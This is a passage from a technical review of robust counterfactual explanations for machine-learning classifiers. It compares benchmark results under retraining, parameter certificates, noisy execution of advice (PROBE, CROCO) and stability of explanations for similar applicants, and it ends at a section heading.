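| Deleted data | Loss of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records | 1.87% |
| Small parameter changes | Random shifts of at most 0.001 to 0.05, without retraining | 0.95% |

Measuring a change by its effect on predictions makes the families of model change comparable. Two networks with different architectures have no matching parameters, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* notes that the parameters of tree models can change a lot after retraining on very similar data. Counting changed predictions misses shifts in probability that don't cross the decision threshold, so Kostrzewa and Zięba also record the average change in predicted probability. Label updates cause the largest average change (0.045), compared with 0.039 for bootstrap retraining.

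Small parameter changes, which RNCE and APΔS guard against, are the mildest kind of model change in the table. Bootstrap retraining alters about five times as many predictions.

### The same advice under different changes

On Breast Cancer, three methods would have seemed almost equally good if tested only under small parameter changes. APΔS kept 94% of its explanations valid under those changes, but only 16% under a new architecture and 11% under a new random start. For the method of Wachter and colleagues, one of the two baselines, validity fell from 96% under small parameter changes to 50% under a new random start. For RBR, the method from *Robust Bayesian Recourse*, it fell from 98% to 62% under bootstrap retraining.

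Other methods did much better. Across all combinations of dataset and family, BetaRCE stayed above 91%, RNCE at or above 95%, and RobX at or above 99.4%.

The HELOC results, averaged over all eight families, show how far each method moved people to achieve this. The distance is the scaled distance per feature, and the second baseline recommends the nearest approved case in the training data:

| Method | Distance | Coverage | Base validity | Empirical robustness | End-to-end robustness |
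|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 0.36 | 99.0% | 100% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.44 | 100% | 99.9% | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| ROAR-LIME | 0.48 | 100% | 93.0% | 92.7% | 86.2% |
| RBR | 0.49 | 100% | 97.6% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Nearest approved case | 0.86 | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| BetaRCE | 0.92 | 99.9% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| RNCE | 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| RobX, balanced | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
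| RobX, strict | 1.37 | 100% | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

RobX was the most robust method on every dataset, and its strict setting always required the largest changes. But the strict setting was barely more robust here than the balanced one. On the diabetes data, it moved people 71% further, and both settings scored 100.0%. Distance alone doesn't explain robustness. On HELOC, RNCE moved people only 10% further than the nearest-approved-case baseline, but kept 99.2% of its explanations valid, compared with 83.1% for the baseline.

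The base validity column matters most for ROAR-LIME, which loses 6.5 points between the last two columns here and lost about 25 points on the wine ratings.

In the table, APΔS surprisingly gave the closest explanations on HELOC, and 94.7% of them survived, although the method had failed badly on Breast Cancer. Even if none failed under small parameter changes, the average survival rate over the other seven families must have been about 94%. A lender that wants to keep its demands low could reasonably prefer APΔS to RobX on these data, since its explanations require little more than a third of the change that RobX's do.

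Kostrzewa and Zięba don't explain the difference between the datasets, but their settings suggest a cause. APΔS needs a radius, which is the largest parameter change it should guard against. They made ten copies of each base model, briefly trained each copy on a random sample of the reserved records, and used the largest resulting parameter change as the radius. Their optimiser typically moves a parameter by no more than about 0.001 per step. The Breast Cancer reserve has 57 records, enough for eight steps in batches of eight, and gave a radius just under 0.008. The diabetes reserve allowed ten steps and gave a radius just under 0.010. HELOC, with 829 reserved records, allowed 104 steps and gave a radius of almost 0.05.

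The radius therefore depended heavily on the size of the reserve. Average robustness also rose with the size of the reserve, from 58.5% on Breast Cancer to 83.5% on diabetes and about 95% on the two larger datasets. APΔS might have done much better on Breast Cancer with a larger radius, although four datasets are too few to be sure.

### Why the certificates still stand

An APΔS certificate covers random parameter changes within the chosen radius, in a network with the same architecture. A network trained from a new random start will almost certainly lie outside that radius, so the drop to 11% doesn't contradict the certificate. The 94% under small parameter changes doesn't contradict it either, because on Breast Cancer the radius was below 0.008, while 15 of the 25 altered networks had parameter changes of up to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05.

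The same reasoning applies to methods that pass tests outside their guarantee. RNCE certified its explanations only for parameter changes up to 0.005, yet between 97.9% and 99.2% survived on average across the eight families. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the models, and warn that a different procedure could invalidate many of the same explanations. The warning is logically sound, but the comparison with the nearest approved case suggests that RNCE's test is also a good practical filter well beyond the small range its proof covers.

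Earlier results for APΔS also show explanations remaining valid under larger model changes than their guarantees covered. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a base network on half of each dataset and a changed network on all of it. On credit data, retraining changed at least one parameter by 1.28, although the guarantees covered changes only up to 0.05. Even so, 94% of the 50 explanations remained valid, and on three other datasets all of them did. The experiment used only one changed network per dataset, so it couldn't show how much these results depended on the particular retraining.

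Marzari and colleagues also prove that two common definitions of a model change each include changes that the other excludes. One limits how far each parameter may move, while the other lets parameters move any distance as long as the prediction for a given case stays the same on average and varies little. So a guarantee for one kind of change doesn't automatically apply to the other.

In a small additional test, Kostrzewa and Zięba tried making the certified range large enough to contain retrained networks. They measured how far apart the parameters were in ten networks with independent random starts and bootstrap samples, and used the largest difference as the radius for APΔS. The radius rose from below 0.01 to between 0.62 and 0.71 on Breast Cancer, and to between 0.89 and 0.96 on the diabetes data. They then tried five cases with each of three base models on each dataset, and APΔS returned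 no explanation for any of them.

The reason is that a range wide enough to include other trained networks also includes very many useless ones. The Breast Cancer network has 2,081 parameters. If each can shift at random by up to 0.6, most of the resulting networks have probably lost what the original learned, and no profile is likely to get the desired prediction from all 1,378 networks that APΔS draws. Even if the ten trained networks made similar predictions, the networks between them in parameter space may not.

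A certificate can also measure the change in other ways and still have a limited scope. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, work with a probability distribution over a network's parameters instead of a single set of values. If the average probability of approval at x′ is at least 1 − δ before an update, they prove that afterwards it is at least

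1 − δ − 2 · √(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over parameters is from the old one. With a starting probability of 0.95, the guarantee stays above one half only if D is less than about 0.1. In their worked example, which adds 1% of the data at a time and trains with a very low learning rate, D never reached 0.0005. A lender can calculate D only after the update, so it can't promise anything in advance unless it also agrees to limit its own future updates.

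### Separate models for tuning and testing

Test leakage occurs when a method has already used the models or data that researchers later test it on. Suppose a search considers 30 possible explanations for one applicant, and 10% of retrained models would reject each of them. If the search keeps any candidate that all 25 test models accept, each candidate has a 7% chance of passing. If the candidates pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. The researcher would then report perfect robustness, even though 10% of retrained models would reject the explanation.

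Kostrzewa and Zięba avoided this by keeping three groups of models separate. BetaRCE used its own 32 bootstrap models to generate explanations, APΔS used its ten briefly trained copies to set the radius, and neither method had access to the 200 changed models used for testing. The researchers also chose every method's settings without using the changed models. For ROAR-LIME and the method of Wachter and colleagues, they used up to 25 refused cases from a separate validation set and picked the setting with the highest validity for the base model, breaking ties by shorter distance.

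A second check on APΔS used fresh random parameter changes to catch candidates that had passed its search by luck. On Wine Quality, APΔS returned an explanation for 99.8% of requests, but only 78.0% of requests ended with an explanation that passed the second check. The share that passed was 85.4% on HELOC and 98.9% on the diabetes data. These failures don't prove that the true survival rate was below the 99.5% target, because the check is stricter than that.

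Separate models don't make a test neutral. BetaRCE's 32 models came from the same recipe as the bootstrap family, so it had prepared for one of the eight changes in particular. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* looks at this directly, by preparing BetaRCE for one kind of change and testing it on another. The target was a survival rate of 90%. The results below, averaged over four datasets, are for explanations that BetaRCE developed from those of DiCE, a method that generates several varied explanations per case:

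| BetaRCE prepared for | Tested on new architecture | Tested on bootstrap retraining | Tested on new random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 93.7% | 87.5% | 93.0% |
| Bootstrap retraining | 92.7% | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| New random start | 92.9% | 80.5% | 91.8% |

Explanations failed most often after bootstrap retraining, whichever model change BetaRCE had been set up for. The paper puts the loss from preparing for the wrong change at no more than about 4 percentage points, the difference between 84.7% and 80.5% in the bootstrap column. A lender that prepared for new random starts and then retrained on a bootstrap sample would see a larger shortfall, since it would have expected about 92% of its explanations to survive and only 80.5% would.

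The 84.7% is also below the target, even though BetaRCE had prepared for that change. With 32 models, the target requires all 32 to approve, and the search may have found points that suit those 32 in particular. It seems sensible to prepare for the harshest likely change, as long as the lender treats the promised rate as approximate.

### Five base models are five repetitions

The benchmark involves hundreds of thousands of checks, but they are not independent. An unusual decision boundary in one base model affects all the explanations generated for it, and each explanation is checked against 200 changed models. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore calculate one result per base model and report the mean and standard deviation of the five results.

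The uncertainty depends heavily on whether the five repetitions or the roughly 56,000 individual checks count as independent. On Breast Cancer, the average empirical robustness of APΔS was 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. With five repetitions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 63%. Treating the checks as independent would give an interval of 58.1% to 58.9%, about a tenth as wide. Even the wider interval reflects only the effect of the random start, because all five base models used the same training and test split.

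On Breast Cancer, APΔS had an average coverage of 90.4% across five base models, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a spread that large is possible only if one model had a coverage of around 55% and the others were close to 100%. All the missing explanations were due to searches that timed out after 30 seconds. APΔS therefore struggled with one network in five, rather than failing for one request in ten on every network, and five networks are far too few to estimate how common such difficult networks are.

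### How much do 25 successes prove?

Suppose an explanation survives all 25 changed models in a family, and that these are independent random draws from the changes a lender might make. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 25 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05

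p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

An explanation with a perfect score could therefore still fail up to about 11% of the time. It would have to survive 59 draws to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

The calculation is reasonable for new random starts, where each changed network is a fresh draw from the same training procedure. It doesn't work for families whose variants the researchers chose in advance. The training-settings family, for example, consists of 19 combinations for one optimiser and 6 for another. These are not a random sample of what lenders do, so a failure rate calculated from them describes only the researchers' list. Adding more extreme learning rates to the list could have raised the rate.

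Pooling applicants does not get around the limit either. If 250 explanations all remain valid on the same 25 networks, that makes 6,250 successful checks but still only 25 networks. Many of the explanations could fail together on the next network.

### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the eight families represents a change in the population. The added records come from the same dataset as the original ones, and the label changes are random. RobX's minimum of 99.4% therefore applies to retraining on much the same data, so it doesn't conflict with its fall to 29% in one of the drifting data streams of Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba.

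Kostrzewa and Zięba acknowledge other limits. They test only small neural networks, because RNCE and APΔS require networks, and only two-way decisions and numeric features. They don't consider features that people can't change, causal links between features, or the time needed to follow the advice, and they don't measure sparsity or plausibility. Some recommendations also make no sense as advice. A person might reduce a debt or, in the diabetes data, lower their body mass index, but they can't change the shape of a tumour, so the Breast Cancer results mainly show how the methods behave mathematically.

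The settings of each method also affect the results. In the BetaRCE paper, RobX did much worse on HELOC after bootstrap retraining, with 81.4% of its explanations surviving in one setting. That setting used a stability threshold of only 0.5, whereas Kostrzewa and Zięba used about 0.74 even in the balanced version. The BetaRCE paper also used larger networks, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

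ROAR's results varied even more. On diabetes data, the BetaRCE paper reports that 42% of ROAR's explanations were valid after bootstrap retraining, at an average L1 distance of 10.9, more than ten times that of an ordinary method. Kostrzewa and Zięba report an average of 93.2% for ROAR-LIME across all eight families, but they count only explanations that were valid at the start. Testing methods on the same set of changed models removes one reason published scores disagree, but a method's ranking can still depend on who tuned it.

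### Software for comparing methods

Several research groups have built software libraries that let others run many methods under the same conditions. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), one of the first, includes 11 methods, three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit) and two types of model. It measures distance, success rate, running time, violations of constraints such as a fixed age, and the number of cases near an explanation that the model approves. Its standard measures don't include validity after a model change.

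One of these measures could count against robust methods. CARLA's redundancy score is the number of recommended changes that an applicant could undo, one at a time, without losing the approval. Such changes are unnecessary for the base model, but they may provide the margin that keeps the explanation valid after retraining. A researcher who selects methods with low redundancy may therefore unintentionally select fragile ones.

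*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) is a library built specifically for robustness, with nine robust methods and four ordinary ones. It can check validity after retraining, validity across different models for the same task, robustness to bounded parameter changes (by proof or by sampling), and the similarity of explanations for similar inputs. The listed checks don't include one for noisy execution. Users can also load explanations generated elsewhere.

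The paper's example compares six methods on the ionosphere dataset, a collection of radar measurements. For a method that finds the closest explanation, 0% of explanations were provably robust to parameter changes of up to 0.005, compared with 51.6% for one that picks the nearest approved case and 100% for RNCE. RNCE accepts only explanations that pass this kind of test, so its perfect score is unsurprising. The paper suggests that a user might conclude from these results that RNCE is the best choice, but the user would learn more by also running the library's retraining test.

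*RecourseBench*, one of the newer and broader libraries, contains 27 methods. In one of its tests, the base model is trained on the original German credit data and the changed model on the corrected version. With a neural network, 92% of the explanations from APΔS were valid for the base model, but only 42% were valid for both models. For ROAR, the figures were 90% and 68%. All of the explanations from LARR, the method from *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, were valid for both models, but none of its explanations for a neural network on COMPAS were valid even before any change. Each of these figures comes from a small sample of at most 50 cases and a single changed model.

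*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 datasets and 14 methods, and fixes the data splits, models and measures so that users can't vary them by accident. It criticises CARLA for leaving too many of these choices open and RobustX for its narrow scope. But CEL measures validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility only for the model that produced the explanation. Its published comparison doesn't include the September benchmark's eight families of model change, although Zięba is an author of both papers. Anyone who wants results for both the original and changed models still has to combine separate code.

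## What if the advice is carried out imperfectly?

The tests so far changed the model but assumed that everyone reached exactly the recommended profile. Experiments on noisy execution keep the model fixed and vary the profile the person reaches. For a linear model, a short formula gives the chance of failure and the margin that would prevent most failures.

### The margin that a random miss requires

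Take a linear score f(x) = w·x + b with approval at 0 or more, and let s be the score of the recommended profile x′. The person ends up at x′ + ε, where the miss ε contains an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ for every feature. The new score is

f(x′ + ε) = s + w·ε.

The last term is a weighted sum of independent normal errors, so it is normal too, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ·‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ is the gradient norm, the greatest rate at which the score changes with distance. The model refuses the person if w·ε is less than −s, which gives the formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues use:

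invalidation rate = 1 − Φ(s / (σ·‖w‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

On the boundary the score s is 0, so the failure rate is 50%. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the gradient norm is 5, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a 5% failure rate requires a score of 1.645 × 0.5, or about 0.82, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.69. Because the score rises by 5 per unit of distance, the person must go about 0.16 past the boundary.

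That distance is 1.645·σ regardless of the weights, but a steeper model needs a higher probability for the same margin. With a gradient norm of 20, that probability is 0.96.

The benefit of extra distance shrinks quickly. Going one σ past the boundary lowers the failure rate from 50% to 16%, a second σ lowers it to 2.3%, and a third to 0.1%. These figures are for someone who moves directly away from the boundary. In the loan example, an applicant who can change only her income has to move 1.8 times as far for the same margin.

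Variation in other features can also make the advice fail. Advice to earn £56,000 failed 16% of the time when only her income varied, with a standard deviation of £1,000. If the loan she needs also varies, with the same standard deviation, the failure rate rises to 29%, although the advice didn't include changing the loan.

### Choosing a failure rate with PROBE

PROBE, the method of Pawelczyk and colleagues, tries to meet the failure rate r that a person has chosen. It starts at the person's current data and takes small steps that reduce a weighted sum of three terms: the amount by which the estimated failure rate exceeds r, the gap between the score and its target, and the distance from the starting data. For a neural network, PROBE computes the slope of the score at each point it reaches and uses that slope in the linear formula.

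A decision tree divides the possible cases into boxes and gives one decision per box, so it has no slope. Multiplying the chances that each feature falls between a box's edges gives the chance of landing in that box, and adding up these chances for the approving boxes gives the exact success rate. A random forest has too many overlapping boxes to list easily, so Pawelczyk and colleagues train a single tree to imitate the forest and calculate the success rate for that tree. The result is exact only for the single tree, not for the forest.

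They tested PROBE on Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit with a target rate of 35% and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The 10,000 draws per case keep the typical sampling error to half a percentage point or less. The table compares PROBE with ROAR, which guards against changes in the model, and with ARAR, the worst-case method that Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf propose in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. Each cell gives the average invalidation rate and the average L1 distance for logistic regression:

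| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 46% at 0.62 | 47% at 0.22 | 45% at 0.49 |
| PROBE | 34% at 1.56 | 28% at 0.63 | 24% at 0.60 |
| ARAR | 2% at 2.68 | 0% at 1.74 | 35% at 1.27 |
| ROAR | 0% at 3.56 | 0% at 2.99 | 0% at 1.74 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues write that PROBE's advice requires changes a third as large as those of ROAR and ARAR and is also more robust. The claim about size is roughly right, but the claim about robustness is wrong for logistic regression, where ROAR failed less often than PROBE on all three datasets and ARAR did so on two. With neural networks, PROBE failed less often than ARAR on every dataset and less often than ROAR on Give Me Some Credit, but in those tests the rival methods found working recourse for at most 6% of people. On Adult and COMPAS, ROAR almost never failed but required far larger changes than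 PROBE, 8 times as large on COMPAS. PROBE's real advantage is that people who accept a higher risk of failure can get advice that requires smaller changes, although a 35% target is a high risk.

On Adult, PROBE's advice also seems to require larger changes than necessary. By the formula, lowering the rate from 46% to 34% takes only 0.03 of extra straight-line distance. This adds at most 0.12 to the L1 distance, even if the change is spread equally over 14 features, but PROBE's recommendations were 0.94 further away than those of Wachter and colleagues. If the search is allowed to change every feature, the older method should have achieved the same 34% at an L1 distance of about 0.74 by aiming for a slightly higher score. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the required score but don't include this simple alternative in the table. On Give Me Some Credit, PROBE added 0.11, which is within the limit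 of 0.19 given by the same calculation.

### When the promised rate is only an estimate

Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, object that PROBE's guarantee applies to its estimate of the failure rate, not to the true rate. If the boundary curves, an estimate based on the slope at one point can make the advice look safer than it is. The formula also requires Gaussian noise.

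Their method, CROCO, draws K random misses and averages the model's probability of refusal over them. Call this average θ. If the model approves at a probability above one half, every refused point has a refusal probability of at least one half, so the share of refused points can't be more than twice the average refusal probability. With an allowance m for sampling error, this becomes

invalidation rate ≤ 2 · (θ + m),

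which holds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−2m²K), whatever the shape of the noise. Guyomard and colleagues use 500 draws and an allowance of 0.1, for which the probability is above 99.9%.

These settings make the guarantee very cautious. Since θ can't be negative, the limit is never below 20%, so CROCO can't guarantee the experiment's lower targets of 5%, 10% and 15%. Guaranteeing 35% requires an average approval probability of 92.5% among the noisy profiles, and the true failure rate will then usually be far below 35%. An allowance of 0.01 would lower the minimum limit to 2%, but would require 50,000 draws for the same confidence.

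Guyomard and colleagues generated 500 explanations per dataset and setting, using neural networks on the same three datasets. PROBE's failure rates frequently exceeded the person's target, while CROCO's were typically below it. This is consistent with the PROBE paper, which reports an average failure rate of 35% for a 35% target on Adult, because an average can meet the target while many individual explanations miss it. CROCO generally achieved its lower failure rates with smaller changes than PROBE, except on COMPAS with a noise variance of 0.005, where the lower rates required larger changes.

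In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) let the person set the probability of approval the model must give, instead of a failure rate. They tested this on ten cases from each of two simulated and two real datasets, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of that in the PROBE experiment. When they raised the target from 0.50 to 0.85, the share of noisy copies that kept the desired prediction rose from 35% to 100% on one simulated dataset and from 22% to 92.5% on iris flower measurements.

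Much of this improvement may be unrelated to noise. The search accepted probabilities up to 0.1 away from the target. At the lower target, the average probability was only 0.45 on the simulated data and 0.42 on the iris data, so the model would have rejected many of those profiles even if people had reached them exactly. A fixed probability also does not account for how steep the score is. For a linear score with σ = 0.1, a probability of 0.85 corresponds to a failure rate of 0.03% if the gradient norm is 5, but 36% if it is 50.

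### Setbacks chosen by hand

Virgolin and Fracaros test each feature against setbacks that could plausibly affect it, instead of applying the same noise to every feature. For *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, they annotated five datasets on credit risk, income, house prices, productivity in garment factories, and recidivism. For example, someone who tries to build up savings may end up 10% above or below the target, and delays in the justice system may make a defendant up to two years older. The annotations also specify which features a person could change and in which direction. Virgolin and Fracaros describe their choices as subjective and expect that experts in each field would make better ones, but even rough annotations seem more realistic than adding the same normally distributed noise to age, savings and marital status.

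The study separates the features that the advice tells someone to change from those it tells them to keep the same. A setback in a feature to change can always be repaired, because the person can do more of what they were already doing, but a change in a feature to keep may be permanent. For example, if a bank stops granting certain loans when inflation is high, an applicant can't bring inflation back down.

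Virgolin and Fracaros look for a plan in which the features to change need little total change, even after the largest expected setback. In their medical example, treating a vitamin deficiency takes 3 units of change and may suffer a setback of 2.5, while lowering blood pressure takes 4 and may suffer a setback of 1. The vitamin treatment is the smaller change, but the blood pressure treatment requires less in the worst case, at 5 units against 5.5. A plan can be robust in this sense without a margin, because a setback that invalidates it takes little extra change to repair. For the features to keep, the search samples 64 nearby profiles and favours explanations for which most of them remain valid.

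To find out how often robust explanations arise by accident, they ran the search with and without these precautions and counted how often both versions gave the same answer, to within 5% of each feature's range:

| Data | Forest, features to change | Forest, features to keep | Neural network, features to change | Neural network, features to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 42% | 44% | 27% | 26% |
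| Income | 4% | 40% | 2% | 52% |
| House prices | 84% | 63% | 97% | 80% |
| Productivity | 57% | 37% | 89% | 42% |
| Recidivism | 37% | 8% | 56% | 1% |

With a random forest, the ordinary search found the best plan for features to change between 4% and 84% of the time, depending on the dataset, so a result from one dataset is a poor guide to another. Results can also differ between the two kinds of robustness. On the income data, the search almost never found the best plan for features to change, but with the neural network it found the best plan for features to keep about half the time. These percentages probably understate how robust ordinary explanations are by accident, because an explanation that differs from the robust one may still be nearly as good. The search is also partly random, so even two identical searches might give different explanations.

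Virgolin and Fracaros then applied 100 random setbacks to each explanation. Setbacks to features that were meant to stay the same often made the intended profile unreachable on the recidivism data, where some features can't move back. This never happened on the productivity data, whose annotations don't restrict any changes. Taking such setbacks into account generally helped, but not on the credit data, where 64 sampled neighbours may be too few to capture an irregular boundary.

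The paper reports that an ordinary plan and its repairs together typically cost 5 to 10 times as much as the original plan, and more than 100 times as much when setbacks affected the features to be changed in the income data. Robust plans cost 1 to 7 times as much as ordinary ones before any setback, but much less to repair. The largest ratios are hard to reconcile with the paper's cost formula, half of which depends on the number of features that someone changes. If a setback affects only the features to be changed and keeps them within their normal range, the repair can cost at most twice as much as the original plan, which limits the total to three times the original cost. The plots may use a different measure of cost, or some setbacks may push features far outside their normal range. The finding that robust plans cost less to repair is more credible than the factor of 100.

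### The worst possible miss

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues require advice to work for every shift in the person's features up to a chosen size. In their tests on five datasets, an attack algorithm found shifts of between 0.01 and 0.000001 standard deviations that invalidated the advice involving the least change. For age in the Adult data, one standard deviation is 13.6 years, so shifts of those sizes would correspond to growing older by about seven weeks or seven minutes. Being seven minutes older does not make someone a meaningfully different applicant, although the exact shift that invalidates the advice may be very unlikely.

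For a linear model with independent features, raising the approval threshold by ε·‖w‖ when generating the advice guards against every shift up to ε. The margin for random noise has the same form, with 1.645·σ in place of ε, so guarding against every shift up to 0.16 also gives the 5% failure rate from the earlier example.

The worst-case approach requires a large margin when ε has to cover most of the misses that might occur. With 14 features and σ = 0.1, about 95% of random misses are shorter than 0.49. Advice that withstands every miss up to that length needs three times the margin required for a 5% failure rate under the random noise. Its own failure rate under that noise is less than one in a million, because most long misses run largely parallel to the boundary or away from it.

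Links between features can change the required margin. Suppose a fall in income reduces savings by the same amount, and the lender's score gives both a weight of 1. If the advice concerns only income, the threshold has to rise by 2.24·ε instead of 1.41·ε, because a fall in income now lowers the score both directly and through savings. A link can also reduce the required rise. If a fall in income reduced debts by the same amount, and debts had a weight of −1, the two effects on the score would cancel out and the threshold would have to rise by only 1·ε. Noise that treats the features as independent doesn't capture either effect.

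In the tests, the adjusted threshold protected every explanation for linear models against shifts of the chosen size, while requiring almost no more change than necessary. For neural networks, the method worked for shifts of 0.001 and 0.01 standard deviations, but some explanations failed at 0.1 and 0.5. Robust advice may not exist for some models. For example, if a model approves people only in narrow stripes, everyone has an approved profile nearby, but no profile is safe when the stripes are narrower than the distance by which people might miss their target.

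Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that robust advice puts the whole burden on the applicant, and propose moving some of it to the lender. They train the model to behave almost linearly near real cases and to rely more on features that people can change. This training increased the share of people with robust recourse by up to 100%. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, and didn't fall at all on three of the five datasets. For a lender that can retrain its model, this approach looks more attractive than asking every refused applicant to do more.

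### Do people miss like a bell curve?

None of these studies measured how far real people end up from a recommendation. Independent Gaussian noise is convenient because it leads to the formula at the start of this section, but several of its features seem wrong for people following advice.

The errors have no reason to be independent, and the correlation between them affects how often the advice fails. For the earlier applicant who aims for £56,000, income and the loan she needs each have a standard deviation of £1,000. The advice fails 34% of the time if bad months lower her income and increase the loan by the same amount, but only 2% of the time if she borrows less whenever she earns less, even though the individual errors are equally large in both cases.

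People also fall short more often than they overshoot. Someone who needs £55,000 may stop trying once they reach it. If nobody overshoots and the shortfalls follow the lower half of the bell curve, a margin meant for a 5% failure rate gives 10%. But an applicant who can see her own income can keep going until she reaches the target, so she may only be delayed. Errors probably also grow with the size of the task, whereas PROBE uses the same noise for a raise of £100 and one of £20,000. Its experiments also treat categories as continuous numbers, so home ownership can take a value such as 0.9 instead of yes or no.

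CROCO and a sampling version of PROBE described by Pawelczyk and colleagues can both use other noise distributions, but someone still has to supply a realistic one, and newer work has not settled what it should be. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026), which also deals with noisy execution, criticises worst-case methods for recommending unrealistic changes.

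*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) adds increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to heart recordings. At a noise level of 0.4, validity fell below 40% for two of the four methods, while the original recordings remained above 65%. Robustness also depended on a recording's original class, so an average can hide a group of people whose advice is much less robust. However, random noise in a heart recording tests the classifier's sensitivity and is hard to see as a patient's imperfect attempt to follow advice.

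A lender could also tell people how far they can deviate from the advice and still be approved. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that return a whole region of valid counterfactuals instead of a single point. In the loan example, the bank could promise approval for any income of at least £57,000 with a loan of at most £11,000, since the lowest score in that region is 0.1. The applicant would then know which misses are harmless, and nobody would have to guess how the misses are distributed. However, the applicant would need a higher income than the £55,000 that would be enough if nothing went wrong. Guyomard and colleagues object that requiring every point in a region to be valid gives people no way to accept a little more risk for a smaller change.

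## Do similar cases receive similar explanations?

The data can also vary before anyone receives advice, for example when a bank rounds an income or two nearly identical people apply. The resulting explanations can both be valid and still recommend opposite actions, so experiments on such changes compare the explanations with each other.

### A tie between two ways to get approved

Suppose a lender approves loans of up to £6,000 and loans of at least £14,000, which it secures on the borrower's home, but refuses everything in between. The nearest explanation is a loan of £6,000 for someone who asks for £9,900, but a loan of £14,000 for someone who asks for £10,100. The requests differ by £200 and the recommended loans by £8,000, which is 40 times as much. The ratio is 4,000 for requests of £9,999 and £10,001, and it grows without limit as the two requests approach £10,000 from opposite sides.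 The worst-case standard described earlier, which lets explanations differ by at most k times as much as the cases, therefore fails for every k.

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* gives a similar example with two features, where a model refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. Two applicants at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre get explanations a full diameter apart, however close together the applicants are. A more exact search wouldn't close this gap, because the shape of the refused region causes it.

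A method could avoid the jump by not looking for the nearest explanation. It could recommend £6,000 to everyone, but then someone who asks for £13,900 would have to borrow £7,900 less, when £100 more would have been enough. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method can avoid this conflict for every model. In the loan example, suppose people can change their request by at most £5,000. Refused applicants who ask for less than £9,000 can then reach only the small loans, and those who ask for more than £11,000 only the large ones. If the recommended change varies gradually with the request, it must pass through zero somewhere between these two groups. An applicant who changes nothing is still refused, so the method must either jump or fail to help someone it could have helped.

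The theorem guarantees only that such models exist. Fokkema and colleagues also show that nearest explanations change gradually if the set of approved profiles is convex, meaning that every profile on a straight line between two approved profiles is also approved. Linear models satisfy this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it.

Only a request of exactly £10,000 is a tie, and exact ties are a tiny share of all possible cases, but far more people are close to one. Everyone who asks for between £9,900 and £10,100 is within £200 of someone who would get the opposite advice. The number of real applicants this close to a tie depends on the model and the population.

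### Adding noise to the inputs

Artelt and colleagues compared the closest explanations with plausible ones for softmax regression (logistic regression extended to several classes), decision trees, and a method that assigns each case to the class of the most similar learned prototype. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature and measured how far the explanation moved. The table gives the range of median L1 distances across the three models. The noise column gives the calculated typical distance between the original and noisy cases.

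| Data | Features | Size of the noise | Closest explanations | Plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 9.3–10.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 23.9 | 23.3–24.1 | 21.4–23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.7–57.7 | 48.8–49.5 |

Plausible explanations were more stable in all nine comparisons, but the gain was large only on the wine data. On the other two datasets, it was 4% to 14%. Plausible explanations were also more stable when the researchers zeroed up to half of the features instead of adding noise.

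The closest explanations differed about as much as the cases did, so the table shows little sign of sudden jumps like the one in the loan example. However, it might miss jumps that affect fewer than half of the cases, because it reports medians. The noise is also large. If the features are standardised, a case that differs by a standard deviation in every feature is hardly similar to the original, and the model may even give it a different decision. The method then looks for changes that restore the original decision, so the two explanations lead to opposite outcomes.

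On the wine data, the plausibility requirement probably pulled the explanations for quite different cases into the same small region, which is a milder version of recommending one profile to everyone. Artelt and colleagues don't report how much larger the recommended changes would have to be to gain this extra stability.

### Offering several explanations

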